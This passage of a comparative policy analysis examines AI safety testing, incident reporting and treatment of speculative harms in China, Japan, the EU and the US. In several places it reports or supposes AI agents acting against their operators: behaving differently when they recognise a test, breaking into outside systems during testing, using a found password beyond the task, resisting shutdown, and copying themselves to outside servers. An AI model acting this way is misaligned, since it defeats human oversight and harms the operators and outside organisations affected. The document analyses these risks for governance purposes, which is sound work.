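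| Model's answers | 1,000 questions per check; 90% must pass | 1,000 questions per check; 90% must pass | Pass mark in main text, sample size in Appendix B |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 sampled; at least 95% refused | 300 sampled; at least 95% refused | Appendix B |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 sampled; at most 5% refused | 300 sampled; at most 5% refused | Appendix B |

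The sample and bank sizes are minimums. "Type of data" here means text, images, audio or video, so a developer that trains on all four now needs 16,000 manual checks instead of 4,000.

The last column matters because the Chinese original, SAMR and SAC's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), marks Appendix B as informative, meaning that its methods are for reference and not required. The list of 31 risks in Appendix A is also informative, although it was a formal requirement in 2024. That change may make little difference, because the standard's main text defines the 90% pass rate by reference to those risks.

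Much of the rest of the assessment consists of reading documents. To check for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), for example, the assessor looks for a written detection plan and records showing that the developer carried it out. The standard has no minimum detection rate, so a developer with a poor method and complete records could pass this item.

Under TC260-003, a developer that missed a pass mark also wasn't automatically rejected. If it failed some provisions, the overall conclusion was that it "partially" met the requirements. It could explain how it would fix the problem, or present proof that a different measure was just as safe. The developer could do the whole assessment itself, but its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters had to sign the report.

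### What a 90% pass rate proves

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable. By the method used earlier for the virology test, the true rate on similar questions lies between about 88% and 92%. (If the bank contains exactly 2,000 questions, the interval for the bank itself is narrower, about 88.7% to 91.3%, because the tester has already tried half of it.)

Chance strongly affects results near the pass mark. A model with a true rate of 89% would score 900 or more about one time in six, and one with a true rate of 91% would fail about one time in eight. TC260-003 does not limit repeated sampling. If the developer of the 89% model drew four fresh samples from a large bank, it would have about an even chance of passing at least once.

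This is good enough to detect common faults. If an update doubled the share of bad answers from 5% to 10%, a test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly reveal it. The test also takes little work. For a text-only service, the minimum samples require people to judge 4,000 training items, 1,000 answers and 600 refusals. At a minute each, that would take one person about 93 hours, or a little over two working weeks, plus the time needed to write the questions. An uplift study with 300 volunteers would take far more work. A small company can also tell from the fixed numbers what it has to do, whereas a European developer must decide for itself whether its samples are "large enough".

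The test can't rule out rare harms, even if none of the 1,000 answers is dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous answers were r, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − r)^1,000, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%. So the test can't rule out a rate of up to about 0.3% with 95% confidence. For a service that gives 100 million answers a day, that could mean about 300,000 dangerous answers daily.

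The real number would probably be much lower, because test questions are deliberately provocative and most users ask about things like recipes and homework. A service can also filter answers before users see them, while the 90% mark applies to the model's raw output. But someone determined to get a dangerous answer may try harder than the people who wrote the test. The calculation is meant to show how little a clean result on 1,000 questions can rule out, not to forecast harm.

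Making the test larger lowers the upper limit only slowly. To bring it down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million answers, none of them dangerous. Reading them at a minute each would take 50,000 hours. Even then, the result would apply only to questions like those in the bank.

The pass mark also gives every failure the same weight, so a dangerous answer about explosives counts the same as a sexist joke. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and lose only 2.5 of the ten percentage points the pass mark allows. Factory inspectors often avoid this problem by sorting defects by severity and allowing no critical ones in a sample. China could likewise allow no failures on some of its 31 risks, although a model with no critical failures in a sample of 1,000 could still have a critical failure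 rate of about 0.3%.

TC260-003 at least mentioned more severe harms. Developers were to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. But it had no test or pass mark for any of these, and the six chapters of the 2025 standard have no equivalent clause. An answer that explained how to make a nerve agent would presumably still fail, perhaps as a danger to national security or to other people's health. But a developer could meet the minimum number of test questions for each risk without including any about nerve agents.

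### Who writes the questions

Companies' scores against the fixed pass marks may not be comparable, because each developer builds its own question bank. A score of 93% on easy questions may be worse than 89% on hard ones. Both texts require the bank to be "representative", but the specific rules that follow address coverage, not difficulty.

Developers may also train their models to the test. As an example of a good safety measure, the 2025 standard has developers write questions that provoke risky output, use them to improve the model and then test it again. This is sensible engineering, but if the same questions end up in the official assessment, a high score may only show that the model learned those answers. Developers must update the question bank at least once a month, which reduces the problem if the new questions are really different.

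Another weakness of the software check of training data is that the software makes mistakes. Sampling error is negligible, because a 10% sample of a billion documents is 100 million. But if 4% of the documents are unacceptable and the software catches only half of them, the measured share of acceptable documents would be 98%, which is the pass mark. This may be why the pass mark is higher for software than for people (96%), who presumably miss less.

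A common question bank would at least make test results comparable. In July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build a national safety benchmark. The centre considered existing frameworks inadequate and wanted a standardised testing platform to help companies comply, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark is to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and *fuzzing*, in which software generates large numbers of unusual inputs.

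The plan also covers 31 risks in five categories. The 2025 standard, which the same centre helped to draft, has the same numbers, so the benchmark probably builds on the standard's list and shares its emphasis on content. None of the six dimensions is about dangerous capabilities such as helping someone to make a weapon, although the tests of "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) could include some. Developers would also have more reason to train their models to pass one shared benchmark than any of thousands of private ones, so the centre would have to keep the questions secret or replace them often.

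The 2025 standard applies to service providers, so even a perfect benchmark would miss some of the risk from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that users can remove or weaken these models' safeguards and that developers can't send a fix to every copy. A chatbot's 90% pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how its model will behave after someone downloads and retrains it.

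### How far politics shapes the tests

Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the national image. Each needs at least 50 questions, so together they make up at least 7.5% of a 2,000-question bank. Some of the other five risks under "socialist core values", such as false and harmful information, can also be political. Counting all eight would raise the minimum to 20%, and developers can add more political questions at their discretion.

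Chatbots must answer political questions about China rather than refuse them all. The bank of questions that a model should answer must cover 13 topics, nine of which are about China, including its political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The model has to answer nearly all of these questions, and in the main test its answers must not harm the national image. Specialised models are an exception. The developer of a medical chatbot, for instance, may leave history out of this bank, but must then add history questions to the bank that the chatbot should refuse.

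The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of the standard in 2024. CSET judged that the draft focused primarily on content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, and listed pornography, hate speech, defamation, copyright infringement and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. That description is partly a matter of labelling, because many democracies also restrict most of these, and only criticism of the Party is specific to China. CSET's claim that political censorship is part of what the Chinese texts mean by safety is better supported. CSET made the same observation in its introduction to a companion standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*.

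Politics can also affect what counts as accurate. Under the 2025 standard, developers must bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". A well-sourced answer about a disputed historical event could therefore count as inaccurate because it departs from the mainstream view.

The overall score has a construct validity problem for anyone outside China who wants to use it. Suppose two models both score 92%, but one fails only on political questions and the other leaks personal data. Chinese officials may consider them equally safe, whereas a European regulator would worry much more about the data leaks. The regulator couldn't tell the models apart from the overall score, but could if each of the 31 risks were scored separately.

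### Grading by setting, intelligence and scale

The same 90% pass mark applies to a homework helper and to a service that gives medical information. The 2025 standard requires extra protection in sensitive settings, but defines it only as "appropriate to the level of risk". TC260's governance frameworks add a way to grade that risk.

Framework 2.0, from September 2025, introduced three criteria: the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The framework has five grades of risk, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, referred to "exploring" methods of grading, so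 the scheme was still tentative.

The three criteria don't determine a grade by themselves, because someone still has to decide how much weight each deserves. Suppose 50 million people use an app that writes poems, while 200 engineers use an AI agent to help run a power grid. Most people would give the agent the higher grade, which means giving its dangerous setting more weight than the app's larger scale.

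Framework 3.0 keeps the same three criteria in its principles and says that measures should match the resulting grade. It has an appendix on grading principles and a longer one on managing the risks of agents. The approach resembles the EU's tiers for AI applications more than its rules for general-purpose models, since two of the three criteria are where a product is used and how many users it has. Officials can find out both without testing the model. The third, the level of intelligence, is harder to establish and would require something like the capability tests that Western governments use.

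Unlike a single pass mark, a risk grade can reflect how bad a harm would be as well as how often it occurs, though how well it does so depends on the formula. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, describe existing schemes for classifying and grading the risks of language models as fragmented. They propose three grades, high, medium and low, based on a modified version of DREAD, a method from computer security. In standard DREAD, an assessor rates a threat's damage, reproducibility, exploitability, number of affected users and discoverability, then averages the ratings.

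An average can understate a severe harm. A threat rated 10 for damage and 2 on the other four factors would average 3.6 out of 10, lower than a nuisance rated 4 on all five. Any official Chinese formula would have to address this problem, for instance by giving a high grade to any threat with extreme damage.

Such a formula may come from TC260, which in 2025 was inviting experts to help write a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body, so the standard could matter a good deal even if it were only recommended. The frameworks already have some practical force. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in the CCTV interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that Framework 3.0 isn't mandatory but regulators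 can use it as a yardstick for companies.

### Testing agents

Question banks suit chatbots better than agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight for under 5,000 yuan. The agent could buy the wrong ticket, exceed the budget and send the user's passport number to a fraudulent website, then write a polite summary. That summary might pass all 31 content checks, because the harm was in the agent's actions.

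Framework 3.0 lists the risks of agents separately, in four groups:

- misuse of identity and permissions, such as an agent using a tool without authorisation
- faulty reasoning and planning, including cases where an attacker changes the agent's goal
- unsafe use of tools, for example when a tool returns poisoned data
- problems with memory, such as false or stolen records

Huxiu's *AI治理正从回答转向执行* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site, notes that the framework covers an agent from design and deployment through instructions, planning, tool use, memory and output to retirement. It also describes a government policy document of May 2026 under which agents may not exceed the authority their users gave them. To check this for the flight, an assessor would need to know what the user had authorised and to have a log of every action. This takes more work than marking an answer, but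 it comes closer to measuring the harm.

An industry guide from June 2026 gives some idea of how such an assessment might work. It comes from Xinhuanet, the website of the state news agency, together with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and other organisations, and isn't a national standard. Cao and Xiang (2026) report in *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* that the guide sorts assistant agents into five levels, from L1 for basic protection to L5 for agents that can withstand persistent, sophisticated attacks. A higher level means an agent is better protected, whereas a higher grade in Framework 2.0 means higher risk.

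Assessors under the guide read documents, check configurations, try to break in and test the agent on realistic business tasks. If an agent moves money, a person must review each such operation. Agents in government offices need both human review and an "ideological security" review, so agent testing covers political content too. The guide's team also recommends building in trusted knowledge from authoritative sources, and Cao and Xiang name Xinhua's news archive as one. This may reduce errors, but Xinhua has an obvious interest in the recommendation.

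A single test before launch is also less adequate for agents. TC260 warns in Framework 3.0 that models which act differently when they recognise a test cast doubt on whether safety evaluations are valid. An agent could behave well on every practice booking but differently with a real credit card. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft the framework, told CCTV News that testing should continue throughout an AI system's life and change as the technology does. He described a mix of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration that also worked on the framework, said in the same report that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength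 of safeguards.

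## Incidents and complaints as evidence

The strictest evidence standard for AI risk would let officials act only after someone had been harmed, or at least had made a credible complaint, and not on a bad test result alone. None of the five governments applies this standard to everything, but Japan's AI law comes closest. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents, most of which involve actual harm, while three US agencies have defined a type of incident that does not have to harm anyone.

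### How Japan investigates cases

Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act tasks the government with analysing cases in which someone infringed people's rights and interests by developing or using AI for a wrongful purpose or in an inappropriate way. The government also collects information on AI trends and considers countermeasures. According to the English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), it then gives companies, research institutes and others guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures".

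If a lender's chatbot revealed customers' debts to strangers, officials could study how this happened, advise the lender to fix it and warn other lenders. The Act gives them no power to fine the lender or order it to switch the chatbot off. If the lender broke data protection law, the data protection authority could act under that law.

The Act doesn't mention publishing the names of companies, but Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan* concludes that the government may publicly disclose relevant information. Because the Act has no fines, bad publicity is probably the strongest pressure the government can put on companies.

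The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) gives the drafters' reasons in a summary of the Act. Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and much of the public was anxious about it. The Act was meant to promote innovation and deal with risks, supplementing the criminal law and industry-specific laws that already applied. A person who commits fraud with a chatbot is still guilty of fraud, so on this view the government mainly needed to find out where the existing laws fell short. The stated ambition was to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and new duties for every developer would have worked against it.

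This means any later rule responds to a problem somebody has actually had, but people have to be harmed before the rule is made.

### The first two studies

The government began work under Article 16 before it set up the AI Strategic Headquarters, the body of ministers that leads policy under the Act. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ法に基づく調査研究等について*, a paper for the headquarters' first meeting, summarises two studies, one on sexual deepfakes and one on AI in hiring and staff appraisal.

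For the first study, officials looked at about 50 web apps that could reportedly produce sexual deepfakes. Only a few still could, because cloud providers had suspended the others or told them to disable the function, which broke the providers' terms of service. The remaining apps easily produced images that people could not tell from real photographs. Officials also found more than 10,000 downloadable programs for generating images and video, some of which could make sexual deepfakes. Cloud providers can't withdraw these programs once someone has downloaded them. The programs took more skill to install, but manuals were circulating and officials judged that secondary school pupils could manage it.

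The evidence about what the apps could do is fairly strong, but the evidence about victims is weaker. Officials counted reports by five newspapers and a broadcaster, which were increasing, and consulted a non-profit organisation that supports victims. The organisation was seeing more cases, and ordinary people were replacing celebrities as the main targets. Cases rose in March and April, presumably because people were misusing photographs from school graduation albums. But growing press coverage could also have led more victims to come forward, and neither count would distinguish this from a real rise in abuse. The Cabinet Office acknowledged that most of the images spread in closed online groups and that it probably couldn't see the full extent of the problem.

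The hiring study found no major problem. Officials interviewed several leading developers, who described measures to keep their systems fair. They also interviewed several companies that used such systems, which said people made the final decisions. Use was still limited. In a 2025 survey, 22% of Japanese job seekers in their early twenties had been through an AI interview. The paper described only one dispute, in which a trade union wanted an employer to disclose how it used AI in appraisals. The two sides settled in 2024.

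This is weak evidence that the systems are fair. Applicants whom a biased system rejects usually won't find out why, so they won't know they have reason to complain. The companies interviewed were also the established ones, and the Cabinet Office itself warned that some newer interview systems might have been designed without enough attention to fairness. A better test would be to send the same CV to each system under different names and compare the results.

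The study shows that Article 16 is broader in practice than its wording about infringed rights suggests. The article also covers "other research and studies", so officials could examine hiring software without first finding a victim, although they couldn't require much of anyone afterwards.

### Japan's planned amendment

In 2026 the government started to move away from relying on past cases. In the second AI Basic Plan, adopted on 14 July, the Cabinet promised to review the rules continuously, including the Act, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026). A Cabinet Office working group first met on 28 October. It was to consider the possibility of powerful AI putting lives in serious danger, through misuse or by behaving unexpectedly.

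日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a report on a Japanese news site, summarises the discussion. One member pointed out that Article 16 assumes an infringement has already occurred, and asked whether the government could demand reports when there was only a danger of one. Another observed that industry-specific laws mostly apply to the use of AI, so nothing governs models during development and experiments. Some members defended the older approach. They didn't want an AI law to cover every risk that existing laws could handle, and worried that companies unsure whether a rule applied to them would hold back.

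The officials' compromise proposal of 11 November divided AI systems into those above and below some level of performance, and risks into specified ones and all others. Only high-performance systems that posed a specified risk would need new binding law. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else, presumably including the hiring software.

A week later the group's outline named the misuse in question as cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, according to 日本時事新聞. Developers of AI that could assist such attacks would have to take safety measures and report to the state, and only those who failed to report or disobeyed an order would be penalised. On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill, which has yet to be submitted to parliament, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*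 (2026). The bill would also make developers report serious accidents, according to a Kyodo story relayed in IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026). If it passes, Japan will investigate most AI case by case but regulate the most capable systems because of what they could do.

### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU already has a reporting duty. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

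- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code of Practice adds deadlines for first reports. Developers who sign it have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The breaches include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), even if the model itself copies them out. Some of the events that developers must report will therefore not have harmed anyone yet.

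The developer must report harm if it reasonably suspects that its model was the cause, even without proof. But the deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, and in some cases it may never find out. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice and the person dies, the family may not know about the conversation, and the doctor may have no reason to ask.

Developers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, have a separate duty under the Act to report incidents to national authorities. This duty covers the subject of Japan's second study, but it doesn't solve the problem of the rejected applicant, because developers can't report discrimination they haven't noticed.

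### "Control incidents" in the US

In summer 2026 it emerged that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each broken into other organisations' computers during testing. In perhaps the most significant case, a system built on OpenAI's models got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests.

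In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA defined such events in their voluntary practices for AI agents. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight".

Suppose a company tells an agent to fix a bug, and the agent finds a password and uses it to open another department's files. If this is significant, it is a control incident, even if the agent changes nothing and nobody outside the company is affected. The company doesn't need to have a written rule against using other people's passwords, because implicit policies count too.

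An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed. The event may still be a cybersecurity incident, a separate category in which the computer system is the target. The AI system is the source of a control incident, so an agent could cause one by making an unauthorised payment, without hacking anything.

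A "near-miss" is a separate category for events that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. If the agent tried the password and it didn't work, that might be a near-miss. So the American categories include events that did no damage, both incidents in which a control failed and near-misses in which it worked.

The word "significant" is the weak point, because the agencies have left a severity scale for future work and each company sets its own for now. Notifying the government is also voluntary, so one company might report an event that another files as a routine bug. The same difficulty could arise between countries in the incident channel with China that the US announced in September 2026.

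### A realised harm, a near miss and a catastrophe

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI had built into the social network X, to undress others in photographs without their consent. At the peak, this happened thousands of times an hour in public posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Regulators did not need an uplift study to establish the harm.

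Governments reacted within weeks, largely without special AI laws. Japan opened an inquiry, and its minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said on 16 January that X hadn't answered a request for immediate improvements (The Vibes, *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns*, 2026). Japan also threatened "all possible measures" (Kwaak, *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action*, 2026). The European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's X Probed by EU Over Grok's Spread of Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Britain's data protection regulator asked whether anyone had mishandled personal data (Bloomberg Law, *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Second UK Probe for Grok Sexualized Images*, 2026).

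This partly supports the Japanese drafters, since European and British regulators could use existing laws. It also shows how much harm can accumulate during a delay, since 1,000 images an hour amounts to 24,000 a day. Japan had already studied sexual deepfakes under Article 16 in 2025, but this general knowledge of the problem wasn't enough to prevent it on one of the largest social networks.

The Grok images probably weren't a control incident under the American definition, because users had asked for them. The definition covers an agent that reads the wrong file and harms nobody, but not a chatbot that carries out abusive requests from thousands of users. This scope is reasonable for a document about controlling agents, but a government that counted only control incidents would miss most misuse.

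A near miss in a test gives the opposite result. Suppose an agent gets past a network filter, reaches the internet and does nothing there before an engineer stops it. Under the American definition this is probably an incident. Because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, it doesn't seem to be a serious incident in the EU unless it amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach. Japanese officials could study it, but there would be no infringement of anyone's rights to analyse. The event is still useful evidence, because it shows that a control failed and lets engineers fix it before anyone is harmed.

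Estimating the risk of disaster from near misses is harder. Suppose developers record 50 harmless escapes from test environments in a year. Those escapes would indicate great danger if one in 100 such escapes causes a major disaster, but not if one in ten million does, and nobody knows the actual rate. Aviation authorities can make better use of near misses because they also have a long record of crashes to compare them with.

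Some harms, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, are too large to wait for. If the chance of one were 1% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of none in the next ten years, so a decade without one would be little help in telling a 1% risk from no risk. The first case would show that the risk was real, but by then it could have killed millions of people. Case analysis works for the Grok images because they were frequent, visible and individually survivable, and a pandemic may be none of these. This is presumably why Japan's working group singled out biological and similar attacks for new duties while leaving other risks largely to existing law.

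### The limits of incident data

Even for common harms, a count of incidents doesn't give a rate without the number of uses. If one chatbot draws 40 complaints over ten million uses and another draws 10 over 100,000, the rates are 4 and 100 complaints per million uses. The second chatbot's rate is 25 times higher, although it drew fewer complaints. Developers know how often their systems are used but often don't publish the totals. The summer incidents prove that agents can break into outside systems during tests, but nobody can calculate how often this happens without the number of comparable tests.

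Reports are also selective. Suppose two developers each run agents a million times. The first monitors its agents closely, catches 90% of control incidents and reports 30. The second catches 10% and reports five. The first reports six times as many incidents, although it had about 33 and the second had about 50. A regulator that punished high counts would therefore give developers a reason to monitor their agents less closely.

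An absence of reports is even weaker evidence. If each victim has a 1% chance of reporting a harm, 300 harms would produce no reports about 5% of the time. A government would need to know how likely victims are to notice the harm, connect it with AI and tell someone. Those chances vary greatly between a deepfake on a public website, one in a closed group and an unfair rejection by hiring software.

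Extra sources help only if they don't miss the same incidents. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティに関する具体的な影響の調査報告書* (2025), a commissioned survey of the concrete effects of AI, used published literature and interviews, so it could hardly include an incident that nobody had noticed. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the victim's security team detected the intrusion independently of OpenAI. A small clinic might not have noticed, so known break-ins probably over-represent targets with good security.

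American officials are still working out how to collect such evidence. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, before the summer disclosures. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing incident information among areas for future work. It covers more than the October definition, including attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, so a reporting scheme based on it could cover both the Grok images and an agent's escape from a test.

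## How governments treat harms that have not yet happened

Japan's planned law would require some developers to guard against AI-assisted biological attacks before one has occurred. In 2024, Chinese standards experts warned that a future AI could become self-aware and try to seize control from people. Both harms are speculative in the broad sense that nobody has observed them, but the evidence for them is very different. Officials who disagree about whether to act on speculative harms may simply have different examples in mind.

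### Four kinds of speculative harm

These harms differ in how much people know about the mechanism, meaning the steps that would lead to the harm, and about the model's ability to do its part:

- *A known mechanism and a measured capability.* Criminals have broken into computers for decades. An evaluator can tell a model to break into a test network and record how often it succeeds.
- *A known mechanism but no measured capability.* Experts know roughly how someone could make and release a pathogen. Until somebody runs an uplift study on a new model, they don't know how much it would help.
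- *An extrapolation from trends.* No current model could cause the harm, but models have been improving in a way that suggests a later one might. An example is an AI system that improves its own successors faster than people can check them.
- *A harm that is only conceivable.* Someone can describe it without contradiction, but has neither a test nor a trend to support it. An AI that becomes self-aware and therefore wants power is an example, since there is no accepted test for self-awareness.

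Extrapolations are sensitive to small differences in the trend. Suppose the longest job an agent can finish on its own would take a person one day. In three years, that length will reach 64 days if it doubles every six months, but only 16 days if it doubles every nine. A few noisy test results may fit both rates.

The list runs from stronger evidence to weaker, regardless of how likely or severe the harm is. A well-measured but trivial harm can therefore rank above a merely conceivable one that could still turn out to be real. Harms move up the list when research finds stronger evidence for them, and "there is no evidence" sometimes means only that nobody has funded a test.

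Large harms usually result from a chain of events, and the evidence for each step may differ. Suppose a model resists being shut down, copies itself to outside computers, earns money to pay for them and fends off attempts to delete it. An assessor who gives each of the four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, would give the whole chain a chance of about 6%. If a test then showed that the model certainly resists shutdown, the estimate would double to 12.5%, but the probabilities of the other three steps would still be guesses. Officials could fairly describe this scenario as either tested or speculative.

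### What "demonstrable" means in the American mandate

According to NIST, CAISI focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" when it evaluates capabilities that "may pose risks to national security". The wording dates from June 2025, and "demonstrable" could refer to either the harm or the capability.

"Demonstrable" more naturally means that an evaluator must be able to show that a model can do something dangerous than that the harm must already have happened. If the harm had to have happened, the centre could test a model's knowledge of nerve agents only after somebody had used a model to make one, which would defeat the purpose of testing and fit badly with the word "may". The term covers measured capabilities, and probably also unmeasured ones if a test is feasible, because a risk can be demonstrable before anyone has demonstrated it. Harms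 that people only extrapolate from trends seem to fall outside the focus, although the focus doesn't rule out other work and "such as" leaves the list of examples open.

Loss of control isn't among the examples. It could qualify on this reading, since an evaluator can test whether a model can copy itself to another machine. But a sceptical official could reasonably reply that loss of control takes a model that is capable and also tends to act against its operators' wishes. A test can bring out such behaviour in an artificial setting, but it is much harder to show that the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. Misuse, by contrast, takes a capable model and a malicious person, and nobody doubts that malicious people exist. This may be why all three American examples are areas where people could misuse AI, though the mandate includes no reasons.

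The centre's focus narrowed less in 2025 than its change of name might suggest. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, an announcement from November 2024, lists areas in which several agencies would test models together, including nuclear, chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks, vital infrastructure and conventional warfare. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention loss of control either. The taskforce continued after the change of government, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

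### Systemic risk and "reasonably foreseeable" effects in the EU

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice for the most capable models, restates them as essential characteristics:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
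- It has a significant impact on the EU market. Under the Act this can be because of the models' reach, or because of harm to society at large, fundamental rights, public security, safety or health that has already happened or is "reasonably foreseeable".
- The impact can spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model.

"Reasonably foreseeable" covers harms that haven't happened, but the definition sets no minimum probability. Most people would call an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital foreseeable, but they would disagree about whether it is foreseeable that a model escapes and survives on the internet for a year. Elsewhere the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so an unlikely harm can still be a large risk if it is severe enough.

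The first condition pushes the EU towards speculative harms, because if only the newest models have a capability, nobody has had much time to see its effects. More familiar harms may fail the same condition. For example, developers who sign the Code should consider non-consensual intimate images when they look for systemic risks, but a developer could argue that much weaker models produce them too.

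The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting wanted to keep this focus on the frontier. In a statement published with the Code in July 2025, they said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and they warned that hundreds of models could exceed that threshold within a few years.

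Signatories look for systemic risks case by case, but they must always assess four: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CSET, 2025). A developer therefore can't leave out loss of control just because it sounds far-fetched.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios that trace how the harm might happen, step by step. For example, a company might use its own model to maintain its computer systems. In one scenario, the model comes across plans to replace it, finds a password, copies itself to a rented server and keeps running there. The company could test whether the model looks for passwords, whether it can copy itself and whether monitoring software would detect these actions. It would then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high".

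The Code requires developers to define measurable tiers, based on capabilities, for the four named risks. For other risks, they can use a different criterion for acceptable risk if such tiers aren't suitable. The requirement matters most for loss of control, which is probably the hardest of the four to define. A company might set the boundary of a tier at "copies itself to an outside server in half of all test runs", which it can check today even if the harm it worries about is years away.

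The boundaries between risk tiers are difficult to justify. Nobody knows whether a model that copies itself in half of all runs is dangerous, or whether one that does so in a tenth of them is safe. Developers set their own tiers, and CSET points out that they need to publish only summaries, and only in limited circumstances. Outsiders may never find out what threshold a company set for loss of control.

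### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a serious risk before scientists have settled whether it is real. The EU treaties make the principle a basis of environmental policy, and European courts also apply it to health. In guidance from 2000, the European Commission wrote that precautionary measures should be proportionate, consider costs and benefits, and be open to revision as new evidence arrives.

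A court case about an antibiotic shows how far the principle goes. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin as a growth promoter in animal feed because officials feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. The manufacturer, Pfizer, challenged the ban in court, arguing that the evidence was too weak, and lost in 2002. The judges held that authorities may act before people fall ill, but not on a purely hypothetical risk based on scientifically unverified conjecture.

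In the antibiotic case, scientists could describe the mechanism but had incomplete data on how often it happened. A harm that is only conceivable would presumably fail the court's test. It is less clear how judges would treat a harm extrapolated from trends in AI, where the data may be good but do not cover the harm itself.

The Code applies the principle to AI fairly modestly. In one of the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide how people read the commitments, signatories recognise the principle's importance where scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment. They conclude that they should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when identifying systemic risks. A trend can therefore lead a developer to identify a risk, but it doesn't by itself stop a release, which depends on the developer's criteria for acceptable risk.

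Other parts of the Code are precautionary without using the word. If a developer can reasonably foresee that a currently acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures before it proceeds. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold.

All of this depends on decent forecasts, and the chairs doubted that the Commission could check them. They wrote that the AI Office had excellent staff but too few, and that it was nobody's job to follow the frontier of AI development and think about what it meant for the Office. They recommended a foresight unit. Without one, officials would have to rely heavily on forecasts from the companies they supervise.

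### Two meanings of loss of control

People use "loss of control" for quite different events. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing about AI. It distinguishes between a system no longer working according to its rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to manage it.

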